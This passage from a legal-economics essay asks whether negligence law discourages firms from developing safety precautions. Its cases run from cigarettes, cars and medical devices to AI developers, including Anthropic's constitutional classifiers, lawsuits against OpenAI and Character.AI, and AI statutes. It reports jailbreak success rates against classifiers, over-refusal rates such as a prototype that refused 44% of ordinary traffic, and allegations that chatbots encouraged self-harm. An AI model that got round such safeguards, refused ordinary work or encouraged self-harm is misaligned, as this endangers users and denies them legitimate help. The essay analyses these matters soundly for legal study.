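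Two legal fears could have stopped XA. The first is the standard-raising effect. American law at the time did not treat cigarettes as defective merely because they were deadly, and Givelber points out that a manufacturer could not be at fault for failing to make them safer if nobody knew how. A safer cigarette would have given smokers a design to cite in lawsuits over any ordinary cigarette sold after it.

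The second fear was that selling XA would amount to admitting that ordinary cigarettes caused disease, which the industry denied in public and in court. For example, when a smoker's lawyers asked R.J. Reynolds whether any of its brands was "safe", the company replied that science had not established smoking as a cause of human disease. An admission would have affected legal claims over cigarettes bought years earlier and might have frightened current customers.

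If Liggett had worried only about a higher standard, it could have protected itself in future by treating the tobacco in all its brands. This would have been expensive, but plaintiffs could no longer have said that its new cigarettes lacked the improvement. Liggett would still have feared making an admission, however, and switching every brand might have made the admission more obvious.

The best contemporary evidence fits the second fear more closely. Helmut Wakeham, a senior researcher at Philip Morris, testified about a "gentleman's agreement" under which cigarette companies did no biological research of their own. Years before that lawsuit, he had written that the "liability suit situation" kept the industry's scientists from contributing to the study of smoking and health. An agreement to avoid biological research keeps companies from learning how dangerous their products are, whether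 or not anyone has a safer design.

*United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) also supports the idea that companies feared an admission. Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking for decades and had suppressed research, with lawyers playing a central part. She ordered nothing against Liggett, which had broken with the rest of the industry in the 1990s. Her findings are much weaker evidence on whether Liggett also feared that courts would require every company to sell something like XA.

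There are commercial explanations too. Palladium is a precious metal, smokers might have disliked the taste, and a result in mice might not have held for people. Fear of liability also did not keep every such product off the market. In 1988 R.J. Reynolds began selling Premier, a supposedly safer cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it. Smokers disliked it, and the company withdrew it within months.

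There is strong evidence that legal fears influenced the industry's research, and moderate evidence that they influenced Liggett's decision about XA. The evidence that Liggett specifically feared a higher standard of care is weak, because almost all of it is equally consistent with a fear of making an admission.

Cigarettes are also unusual. Most firms that leave a known danger in place risk paying for later injuries, but as Givelber explains, cigarette companies had reason to expect most claims to fail because smokers knew of the danger. Like the careful firm in section 1 that paid nothing for accidents, they therefore had little to gain in court from a safer product.

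### Car makers and California's smog rules

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing or installing pollution controls. The companies had also agreed to share their patents on such devices without royalties, so none of them could gain a lasting advantage by inventing a better one. Puller's model in section 3 predicts little research under those conditions.

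The standard the car makers had reason to fear came from regulators. A 1960 California law required exhaust controls on new cars once the state had approved two workable devices, so a car maker that perfected a device would help trigger the requirement for itself and everyone else. The car makers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside companies, and the car makers then equipped their 1966 models with their own controls.

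This sequence is moderately good evidence that the companies had been holding back, but a firm facing a deadline may accept a more expensive and less reliable design than it would if it had another year to improve it. Car buyers also had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, since most of the harm fell on other people, and that alone could explain the slow progress. The case ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The companies promised not to restrain competition in pollution controls but admitted no wrongdoing, and no court heard the evidence at trial.

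The outside inventors succeeded where SawStop failed because California's law automatically made their devices mandatory, while Gass had to persuade one jury or agency at a time.

### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo is the usual example of a company that gave a safety invention away. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed a seat belt that crosses the chest and lap and fastens with one hand, and Volvo began fitting it to cars in 1959. In the popular story, the company then gave up its patent so that every car maker could save lives.

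Volvo applied for patents on Bohlin's three-point belt and received an American one in 1962, so it kept ownership of the design, contrary to the popular story. The company says that it let other manufacturers use the belt without charge. That may well be true, but the usual source is Volvo's publicity from decades later, which is weak evidence of its managers' motives at the time. Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven had already patented a three-point belt in the United States in 1955, so competitors may have had other designs to work from, and Volvo may have given up less in royalties than the popular story implies.

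Volvo also had little reason to fear a higher standard of care. American courts had not yet accepted that a car maker had a duty to protect people in a crash it did not cause. A federal appeals court rejected that duty as late as 1966, in *Evans v. General Motors*. The first influential decision to accept it was *Larsen v. General Motors* in 1968. Volvo was also already fitting the belt to its own cars, so a stricter standard would have cost its competitors more.

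Volvo may have made the decision out of concern for people's safety or because it wanted to be known for safe cars, especially since the belt protected its own customers and their passengers. Either way, the case shows only that a firm may share a precaution when sharing carries almost no legal risk.

### What lawsuits cannot show

These cases don't show how often firms hold safety technology back. SawStop became famous because its inventor was a patent lawyer who could sue and who testified for injured users. The cigarette companies' internal papers became public because governments and smokers spent years demanding them. If a company's own engineers find a better precaution and the company quietly drops it, there is no disappointed inventor to expose the decision, and the public may never learn of it.

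Firms that adopt a better precaution without argument are just as hard to count, because nobody sues them for it. We therefore can't tell whether two or three notorious refusals came from ten opportunities to improve a product or from ten thousand.

Lawsuits also distort the evidence of motive. An antitrust plaintiff has to suggest why competitors would conspire, so the plaintiff will emphasise fear of liability if that is the best motive available, and the defendants will emphasise cost. A company can usually keep its lawyers' advice confidential, so the document that would best show whether liability changed a decision is among the hardest to obtain. Where a court does force its release, a judge probably already suspects the company of fraud.

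## Statistical studies of liability and safety innovation

Unlike the documented cases, statistical studies can include firms that were never sued. However, they rarely measure the standard of care itself. Most instead compare industries, places or periods with different lawsuit costs.

### Liability costs and research spending

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) examined whether large American manufacturers in the 1980s spent more on research, relative to their size, when their expected liability costs, measured by the price of insurance, were higher. At the average liability cost in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to firm size by 15%. The effect was negative only where liability costs were very high. Rose-Ackerman (1994) wrote in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* that eleven industries fell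 into that group, including one that contained asbestos manufacturers and another that contained makers of fireworks and battery acid. She thought the evidence available at the time was inconclusive overall.

The 15% figure comes from comparing firms in different industries over a few years, so other differences between the industries may explain part of it. Insurers may also charge more to firms that launch many new products, in which case research raises premiums rather than the reverse.

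Viscusi and Moore found a stronger positive link for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes. They connect this to the growing importance of design-defect claims. A new design can raise the standard in such cases, so if this effect were large, liability should have discouraged spending on product research the most. The positive link is therefore some evidence against a large effect on total research. But total research includes work on speed, cost and appearance. A firm could also move money from precautions that courts might require to other projects without changing its total, much as the polluter in section 2 chose the cleaner process over the better scrubber.

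### What doctors buy when states cap damages

Many American states limit the damages a plaintiff can collect for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, used these caps to study medical devices. Patients mostly sue the doctor, who buys the device from the inventor. Fear of a lawsuit might make a doctor avoid a promising but risky device, as Parchomovsky and Stein worried, or buy one that makes an accident less likely. A cap weakens both motives, so in theory it could raise or lower the demand for new devices.

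The data cover patents in the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1985 to 2005. In that period, 25 states introduced or removed caps. Galasso and Luo compared each state's patenting with and without a cap, after allowing for national trends and lasting differences between states. The intervals in the table were calculated from their standard errors.

| Type of patent | Estimated change under a cap | 95% confidence interval |
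|---|---|---|
| All medical devices | −14% | −23% to −3% |
| Surgery | −17% | −25% to −9% |
| Orthopaedics | −17% | −29% to −3% |
| Optics | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Dentistry | +6% | −6% to +19% |
| Non-medical measuring instruments | −3% | −13% to +9% |

Surgeons and orthopaedic specialists faced roughly a 20% chance of a malpractice claim each year, compared with less than 3% in dentistry and optics. Patents therefore fell most in the fields where doctors were most likely to be sued, which suggests that liability had been creating demand for devices that help doctors avoid lawsuits. The effect took five or six years to become noticeable. Texas and Ohio removed their caps for part of the period, and each then produced about 50 to 60 more device patents a year than expected based on similar states. Galasso and Luo found no clear change among the patents that later inventors cited most or least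 often.

These results fit section 3's point that an inventor who does not engage in the dangerous activity can profit by selling precautions to people who do. They provide much less evidence about the standard-raising effect, because a cap changes what a negligent doctor pays without changing what counts as negligent. Medical custom also usually sets the standard for doctors, so a new device would raise that standard slowly.

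The theory behind the study leaves out the standard of care altogether. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, give a simplified version in which a firm chooses how much research to do on a new technology. The firm earns b from using a technology, which injures someone with probability r, and each injury costs the firm H in expected liability. The best amount of research is

(b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N)H

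where N is the new technology and O the old one. If the new technology is safer, r_O is larger than r_N, and a higher H always encourages research. The firm is in effect strictly liable, so it never has a reason to fear a better precaution.

Doctors helped to invent 19% of the devices in the patents from 1990 to 1996. Caps reduced doctors' patents by about 35% and other inventors' by about 19%, although the second figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A doctor who invents a precaution may later have to use it, so a strong standard-raising effect should have made doctors patent less when liability was heavier, but they patented more. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because the gap between the two estimates is about as large as its standard error, and one doctor among thousands can hardly expect to change the standard alone.

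A fall in patents is also consistent with two of the claims that section 1 separated. Inventors may be inventing less, or inventing as much as before but keeping the results secret.

### Whether practice follows the legal standard

Michael Frakes's study of surgery rates, mentioned in section 4, examined a change in the standard itself, from local to national custom. Galasso and Luo call the resulting changes in treatment and testing substantial, and add that Frakes and Jena (2016) showed that changing clinical standards can improve the quality of care.

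This work supports one step in the argument, that people who want to count as careful do what the standard requires. It separates the effect of the standard from that of the general cost of liability better than the study of caps does, because the change was to which conduct counted as negligent. But the standard changed because states changed whose customary practice defined it, not because of an invention, so a doctor could not have prevented the change by doing less research.

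Galasso and Luo tested whether the switch to national standards affected device patents, and found a small negative effect that was not statistically significant. They had no firm reason to expect either a rise or a fall, because a national standard should help inventors whose devices suit the procedures most doctors use and hurt those whose devices suit a local practice that is dying out. The result therefore does not show whether inventors would hold back if their own discoveries raised the standard.

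### Where lawsuits reduced innovation

In 1990 Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt because of the many lawsuits against it. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer, in more than 600 suits across 44 states. DuPont won them all, but this took ten years and cost over $40 million, while its revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. It stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and several other large suppliers left the market too.

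Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices, whose suppliers had not changed their policies. In their Brookings article, *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, they estimate that implant patents were about 35% lower than if they had grown as fast as the others. Patenting of the polymers did not change significantly. Patients' fear of implants, implant makers' own legal risks and stricter regulation might also have reduced patenting, but Galasso and Luo tried to rule these out.

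The implant study is the clearest statistical evidence of liability reducing innovation, but it doesn't show the standard-raising effect, because nobody had found a better precaution that suppliers feared having to use. DuPont left the market because defending lawsuits cost thousands of times what the business earned, even though the courts agreed it was not liable. The implants that were never developed presumably included safe as well as dangerous ones.

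Lawsuits against the device makers themselves had a different result. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them were defendants in 37 large groups of lawsuits, which together included more than 215,000 individual cases. While a group of lawsuits was under way, usually for about seven years, the defendant introduced new products about 40% more slowly in the category concerned. Launches recovered soon after the litigation ended, and patenting did not fall. Products launched after litigation also had fewer and less serious reported accidents than earlier ones. (Galasso and Luo's short summaries give no margin of error for either the 35% or the 40%.)

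A firm that keeps inventing but delays its launches behaves roughly as the standard-raising argument predicts. While new claims are still arriving, a safer model can become evidence for anyone injured after its launch, despite Rule 407. But the lawsuits may instead have caused delays by taking up managers' time and money or putting customers off. Firms in the same category that were not defendants also slowed down, though by less, perhaps because they feared the same lawsuits or the same loss of customers. It would help to know whether firms delayed safer products longer than products with only cosmetic changes. If they delayed both equally, fear of creating evidence would be a poor explanation.

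The same study contains some evidence about secrecy. Between 1999 and 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, kept accident reports for about 100 types of device out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that whether such reports were public substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. Firms therefore have a legal reason to want accident reports kept private. But an accident report reveals a danger, not how to prevent it, so the finding is more relevant to Ramakrishnan's worry about investigating risks than to whether firms publish better precautions.

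### Safer scanners without a change in liability rules

In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The hospital had wrongly set up a CT scanner, a machine that builds detailed images from many X-rays. Newspapers covered this and similar accidents for two years. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examined whether manufacturers responded by inventing safer scanners.

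The study compared eight patent categories concerned with limiting radiation with 132 other categories for the same kinds of machine. From 2010 to 2015, the safety categories each gained an average of 1.78 extra patents a year relative to the others, an increase of about 110% on the 1.63 they would otherwise have had. The p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.4 extra patents, so the increase could have been small or very large. Comparisons with other kinds of medical device gave increases of 36% to 87%. Manufacturers also applied to sell about 30% more new radiation scanners relative to other devices, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

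The FDA concluded that the manufacturers had not broken its rules, and courts cleared them of liability. Publicity and customer demand therefore explain the response better than any change in the manufacturers' own legal position. Liability may still have contributed through the hospitals, which had made the errors and could expect lawsuits if they repeated them. A hospital might buy a safer scanner both to reassure patients and to avoid being found negligent, and researchers cannot separate these motives using patent data.

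According to Brookings, all the major manufacturers also revived a method of constructing images that the industry had left unused for years. It could reduce radiation by as much as 80% or 90% in some applications, but it was slow and produced images that radiologists were not used to. Before the accidents, doctors had mainly wanted speed and sharp images. A plaintiff who found the unused method in a manufacturer's files could have presented it as a precaution held back for fear of liability, much as SawStop presented the table-saw brake. But ordinary demand explains why manufacturers dropped the method and why they returned to it.

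### A study that could isolate the effect

None of these studies isolates the standard-raising effect, because none compares firms whose legal standard responds to innovation with similar firms whose standard does not. A legislature could create such a comparison by giving the makers of some industrial machines a complete defence for ten years if they met a published technical standard, while makers of similar machines remained subject to juries that could consider any precaution known at the time of sale. The published standard would start at the level courts already demanded, and damages for falling short would be the same for both groups. A lottery could decide which types of machine got the defence.

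Before looking at the results, engineers would sort each innovation by whether it added to the required precautions or only made one of them cheaper. If the standard-raising effect matters, the firms facing juries should differ from the protected firms as follows.

| What to measure | Firms with a responsive standard, compared with those whose standard is fixed |
|---|---|
| Research spending and patents on additional precautions | Lower |
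| Research spending and patents on cheaper versions of required precautions | About the same |
| Use of additional precautions once they are public | Higher |
| Publication of additional precautions by firms whose rivals face similar costs | Lower |

A fall in safety research alongside greater use of known precautions would be hard to explain unless negligence law was discouraging innovation. Customers who cared more about safety would normally increase both, and so would heavier damages if courts often penalised careful firms by mistake. Data on research spending has to come from confidential company records, because patents alone would not show whether a firm had stopped inventing or had only stopped disclosing its inventions.

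The best industry for the study would be one in which customers pay for some of the benefit of added safety. If they paid nothing for it, even firms with a fixed standard would have no reason to research additional precautions, and the study would find no difference. If they paid for most of the benefit, firms would have little to fear from a higher standard.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that manufacturers should not face product liability suits under state law over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits over those devices then declined. Researchers could compare safety innovation in the protected devices and in others before and after 2008. This would be only a rough test of how juries' influence on the standard affects innovation, because the ruling also reduced the total amount of liability and the protected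 devices tend to be the riskiest.

Any such study would need a great deal of data. The scanner study had eight safety categories, and a change had to be about 1.6 patents a year in either direction to be statistically significant. Each category would have produced only 1.63 patents a year without the accidents. With the same margin of error, the effect of a liability rule that eliminated safety patents would barely have been statistically significant.

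## Which AI safety measures the law could require of developers

Someone who sues an AI developer for negligence has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. It might be an alignment technique (a training or design method intended to make an AI system act as its developers want), an evaluation (a test of what a system can do or tends to do), or safety tooling, such as a filter that several developers can use. Courts would need different evidence for each, so some discoveries would raise the standard of care faster than others.

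### Techniques, evaluations and tools

Unlike a radio, which will work on one tug as it does on another, an alignment technique that works on one model may fail on a model with different training data or make it refuse too many harmless requests. A plaintiff would need an expert to show that the technique would have worked on the defendant's model without too much expense or loss of usefulness.

Even models from one company can behave very differently. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how three of Anthropic's Claude models handled a narrow task, screening biological sequences for danger. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6%. We can't tell from these figures which safeguards caused the refusals, but they suggest that a result from one model is weak evidence about a competitor's. When a developer publishes a technique,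 its own legal position therefore changes at once, because it already has proof that the technique works on its model, while its rivals' position should change slowly, because somebody has to reproduce the result on other models first.

An evaluation prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result. Suppose a $1 million test has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause $30 million of expected harm and would cost $10 million to fix. On average, the test and any fix cost $2 million and prevent $3 million of harm, so a careful developer would run the test. But if courts would not fault a developer for skipping the test, skipping it saves the developer $2 million on average. A developer that runs the test and finds the flaw has to pay for the fix, because it would otherwise be leaving in place a danger that its own records show it knew about. This example puts Ramakrishnan's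 worry about investigating risks in dollar terms.

Safety tooling raises the legal standard of care fastest if its maker gives it away. If 20 developers could each spend $2 million to build a monitoring tool that would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm from their own products, the Hand formula would not require any of them to build it. But if one developer builds the tool and shares it, and installing it costs each firm $0.1 million, the formula would require all 20 to use it. Society gains a net $26 million, but the builder has spent $2.1 million and its rivals must each spend $0.1 million. A careful developer would therefore rather wait for a government or a charity to build the tool.

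### Anthropic's classifiers under the Hand formula

Constitutional classifiers are a useful test case because Anthropic has published figures on how much they cost and how well they protect. They are filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, and block an answer that seems likely to help someone make, for example, a chemical weapon. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block.

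*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses less compute. The table also uses figures from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters | 0.05% of requests |
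| Protection | Success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4% | Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |

The later version needs less computation because it checks requests in two stages. A very simple detector, called a probe, uses the internal calculations that the guarded model has already made. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that needs more computation, and the system combines the two scores.

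Protection also makes a model less useful. An early prototype of the first version resisted more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. No court would expect a developer to sell a product that refused almost half of its customers' requests. Sharma and colleagues then improved the filters until few ordinary users would notice them, although they still wrongly refused questions about chemistry more often than other questions.

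A lawyer would have to be careful with the improvement between versions. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the earlier figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new design with their own implementation of the older one, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%. By that comparison, the drop is only about a third.

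The evidence that the new system protects better is also weaker than it looks. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would expect to find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on the new system, and they would find one or none about one time in nine even if it were no better. The evidence that the new system needs much less computing power is much stronger.

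To apply the Hand formula, a court would have to convert these figures into money. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year running its model and answers 10 billion requests, and each extra refusal costs the developer or its users $1. Suppose also that the disaster it wants to prevent would cost $100 billion. None of these amounts comes from Anthropic.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
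| Computing | $237 million | $10 million |
| Extra refusals | $38 million | $5 million |
| Total yearly burden | $275 million | $15 million |
| Fall in the yearly probability of disaster needed to justify it | 0.275 percentage points | 0.015 percentage points |

If the filters cut the probability by 0.1 percentage points, they would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year. Under the formula, the law would require the later version but not the first, which costs more than the harm it would prevent. A careful developer with no filters would then have to spend $15 million on them, like the firm in section 1 whose optional precaution became cheap enough to be required. A developer that already used the first version voluntarily would save $260 million, so it would have a strong reason to do the research.

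The published figures are not enough to calculate how far the probability of a disaster falls. Blocking 95% of attempts need not prevent 95% of disasters, because a determined person can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. On the other hand, one useful answer is seldom enough to build a weapon. In a deliberately simple model by Sharma and colleagues, an attacker needs help with a series of steps and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. The attacker would get detailed answers to all of ten steps only 0.6% of the time.

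Nobody knows how many people would try, either, or how many of them could carry out what they learned. A developer could argue that its filters prevent little harm if the same information is available from a competitor's unprotected model. As more competitors install filters, that argument weakens and the case for requiring the remaining developers to install them strengthens. The papers also leave out what Anthropic spent on research, training data and testing, and a smaller developer might have to spend that money again.

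A rival might be able to reuse part of that work. The separate classifier takes text as input, so it could in principle guard another company's model. But the probe uses the internal calculations of one model, so a rival would have to train its own. A plaintiff who wanted to use the 1% figure against another developer would need evidence that the method would work on that developer's model with similar overhead.

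### What plaintiffs say developers could have done

The injury suits so far concern simpler safeguards. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for negligence, strict product liability and wrongful death, among other claims. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

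The main safer alternative in the complaint is a rule that OpenAI had already used. From July 2022 to May 2024, its guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests involving self-harm. OpenAI then replaced that rule with an instruction to give users space to feel heard, direct them to sources of help, and not end the conversation. The Raines add that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT refuse outright, because it still did so for copyrighted material.

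It is easy to prove that a safeguard was feasible if the company had already used it. It is harder to prove that the safeguard would have been safer, since a flat refusal might leave someone in a crisis with nobody to talk to. The lack of evidence on this point could hurt OpenAI more than the Raines, because under one of California's tests for a defective design, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

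The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation software, which detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, flagged 377 of their son's messages, and that OpenAI did not use it to end the conversations. High accuracy doesn't by itself justify ending a conversation after one flag. If one message in 1,000 showed real danger and the software classified 99.8% of all messages correctly, about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms. A rule that responded to hundreds of flags on one account would make far fewer mistakes, and it is closer to what the Raines needed.

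The Raines' use of evaluations comes nearest to the standard-raising effect. In August 2025 OpenAI published test results for a new model, GPT-5, and for GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. According to Edelson PC, GPT-4o had scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in longer conversations. The Raines argue that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to encourage longer conversations and so should have tested them from the start. By publishing a better test and an honest comparison, OpenAI gave the plaintiffs evidence to use against GPT-4o.

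But the result also shows a danger in GPT-4o. OpenAI could have published only GPT-5's score, and a cautious lawyer who read the complaint might recommend doing that.

TIME reports that the Raines' lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That is more than an ordinary negligence claim requires, but it would help explain why so much of the complaint is about what OpenAI had tested, detected and changed.

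Other plaintiffs make broader claims. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for ChatGPT user Allan Brooks, accuses OpenAI of cutting safety testing short and giving users no warning, and asks the court to compel "reasonable safeguards". The Florida Attorney General has also filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of the state, under a state statute and the common law.

The litigation against OpenAI was still growing on 16 October 2026, when Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In April, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, proceed with its case. The ruling concerned whether this suit could run alongside one for his mother's estate in state court, so it did not decide which safeguards OpenAI owed anyone (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s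 suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The state court had combined the mother's case with about a dozen others.

The best-known suit against Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, ended without such a decision. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died. She alleged that the company had no proper measures to stop him forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot and did not respond adequately when he mentioned self-harm. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the defendants settled her case and four others in January 2026 and that the terms were not immediately available.

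Character.AI changed its product before it settled. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* reports that the company announced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after two lawsuits. In autumn 2025, it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations. Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit* quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers encouraging other technology companies to adopt similar standards. A settlement creates no precedent, but if competitors adopt such standards, later plaintiffs can cite them as common practice.

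Character.AI's bankruptcy is another obstacle for anyone hoping to recover money from the company. It filed in October 2026 and planned to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million, according to WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). Liability may not have been the main cause of the bankruptcy, since Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions serious trouble with revenue as well as the lawsuits.

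Bankruptcy ordinarily halts private suits against a company, but a state can usually continue an enforcement case. Kentucky's attorney general has brought such a case against Character.ai. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports that newly unredacted parts of the complaint describe harmful conversations from 2025, but that he could not reproduce the behaviour after the company added safeguards.

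### Technical standards as evidence

Courts have decided little about AI safeguards, so plaintiffs and defendants will look for other signs of what a careful developer does. One is a technical standard, an agreed way of doing something, usually written down by an industry body or government agency. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American decisions about older technologies and found that complying with a standard is almost never a complete defence and that failing to comply is seldom enough to prove fault. Their sample is fairly small, and they used ChatGPT to help research and draft the article, but their findings are consistent with how courts treat custom (section 4).

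They expect AI standards to matter mainly as evidence, often in support of an expert witness. The standards they describe include management frameworks, such as the US government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A company follows these by identifying risks, testing its systems and documenting its decisions, but doing so does not show that a particular filter was good enough. An evaluation method or a rule for monitoring users would be more useful as evidence for an injured person.

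Few of those more specific methods have become formal standards, and developers describe many of their tests in reports on their own models. Hurwitz and Lu think courts trust a standard more when it looks tested and stable. If so, courts would give more weight to an evaluation that several companies have used for years than to a better one published last month, and better methods would take longer to raise the legal standard of care.

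Courts sometimes accept a standard that appears after an injury as proof that a precaution was feasible earlier, but not as proof that a careful firm would have taken it at the time. Hurwitz and Lu expect disputes over such evidence to become routine because AI developers change their products so often.

A developer can also use its internal rules to show that it was careful, but a plaintiff can argue that the developer increased the danger by breaking them. This matters more once a statute requires the developer to publish its rules.

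### Which laws refer to current practice

California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules that refer to what developers know or do. Most of these rules do not give injured people a right to sue.

| Rule | How it refers to current practice | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers explain how they use standards and best practices | The state attorney general |
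| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | The state attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories promise "state-of-the-art" safety work | The European Commission, through the AI Act |
| EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | Courts ask what safety people may expect and what science could discover | Injured people, under national laws that implement it |

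SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, decides on safeguards, and incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The developer must follow its framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

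SB 53 does not require any particular technique, evaluation or tool. If a competitor invents a better filter, a developer has to explain its approach to best practices, but it has a duty under SB 53 to use the filter only if it promises to. One developer's invention therefore does little to raise the standard that SB 53 sets for others, and the statute gives developers some reason to keep their promises modest.

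Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue under SB 53, but people injured by a model cannot. Those injured could still bring an ordinary negligence suit and use the developer's published framework as evidence. California law also lets courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of injury that the statute was meant to prevent. It is unclear whether this presumption would apply to a developer that breaks its own framework. In most chatbot cases it probably would not, since SB 53 is concerned with events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

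New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is close to a negligence test enforced before anyone is hurt. Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the Act much closer to California's, requiring developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. Injured people cannot sue under either Act, but complying with the Acts does not protect a developer from other lawsuits. California's SB 813 proposed that protection (section 9).

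The EU Code comes closer to a responsive standard. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, commits signatories to a state-of-the-art safety framework and to evaluations that are at least state of the art. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond accepted best practice.

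Read literally, this test is more demanding than one based on custom. A new evaluation could change what every signatory has promised to do before most of them have adopted the evaluation, so a company that publishes one may raise its own costs as well as its rivals'. The Code also recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, which rewards research that makes precautions cheaper. But the forefront of research is hard to identify, and a developer can argue that one promising paper has not changed it.

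The Code gives injured people no right to compensation. The AI Act also lets companies show compliance by following officially recognised standards, but Hurwitz and Lu point out that this creates a regulatory presumption and does not define negligence. National courts will have to decide how much weight to give that presumption.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 is the rule in the table most likely to affect payments to victims. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, whereas American courts have not settled whether chatbots are products. The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Claimants have to show that the product was defective,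 meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, but they do not have to prove negligence.

Article 7 directly limits how far a better product can raise the standard for others. A product is not defective for the "sole reason" that a better product, including an update, is already on the market or appears later. If the Directive had applied to GPT-4o, the release of GPT-5 would not have been enough to make GPT-4o defective. Because the rule covers only the "sole reason", a claimant could still use the better product together with other evidence, such as a test showing that the older model gave dangerous answers in ordinary conversations.

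The clause also protects AI developers less than it protects a lawnmower maker. Courts normally judge a product's safety as of the date it went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control of it after that, they can use the date that control ended. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers keeps control throughout, and can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. A model that someone downloads and runs independently may leave the developer's control much earlier.

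Under the Directive, a manufacturer has a defence if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a developer cannot defend itself by saying it had not read the research. The defence therefore depends on what anyone could have learned, unlike the American rule that a firm with superior knowledge must use it. Member states can restrict the defence in some circumstances.

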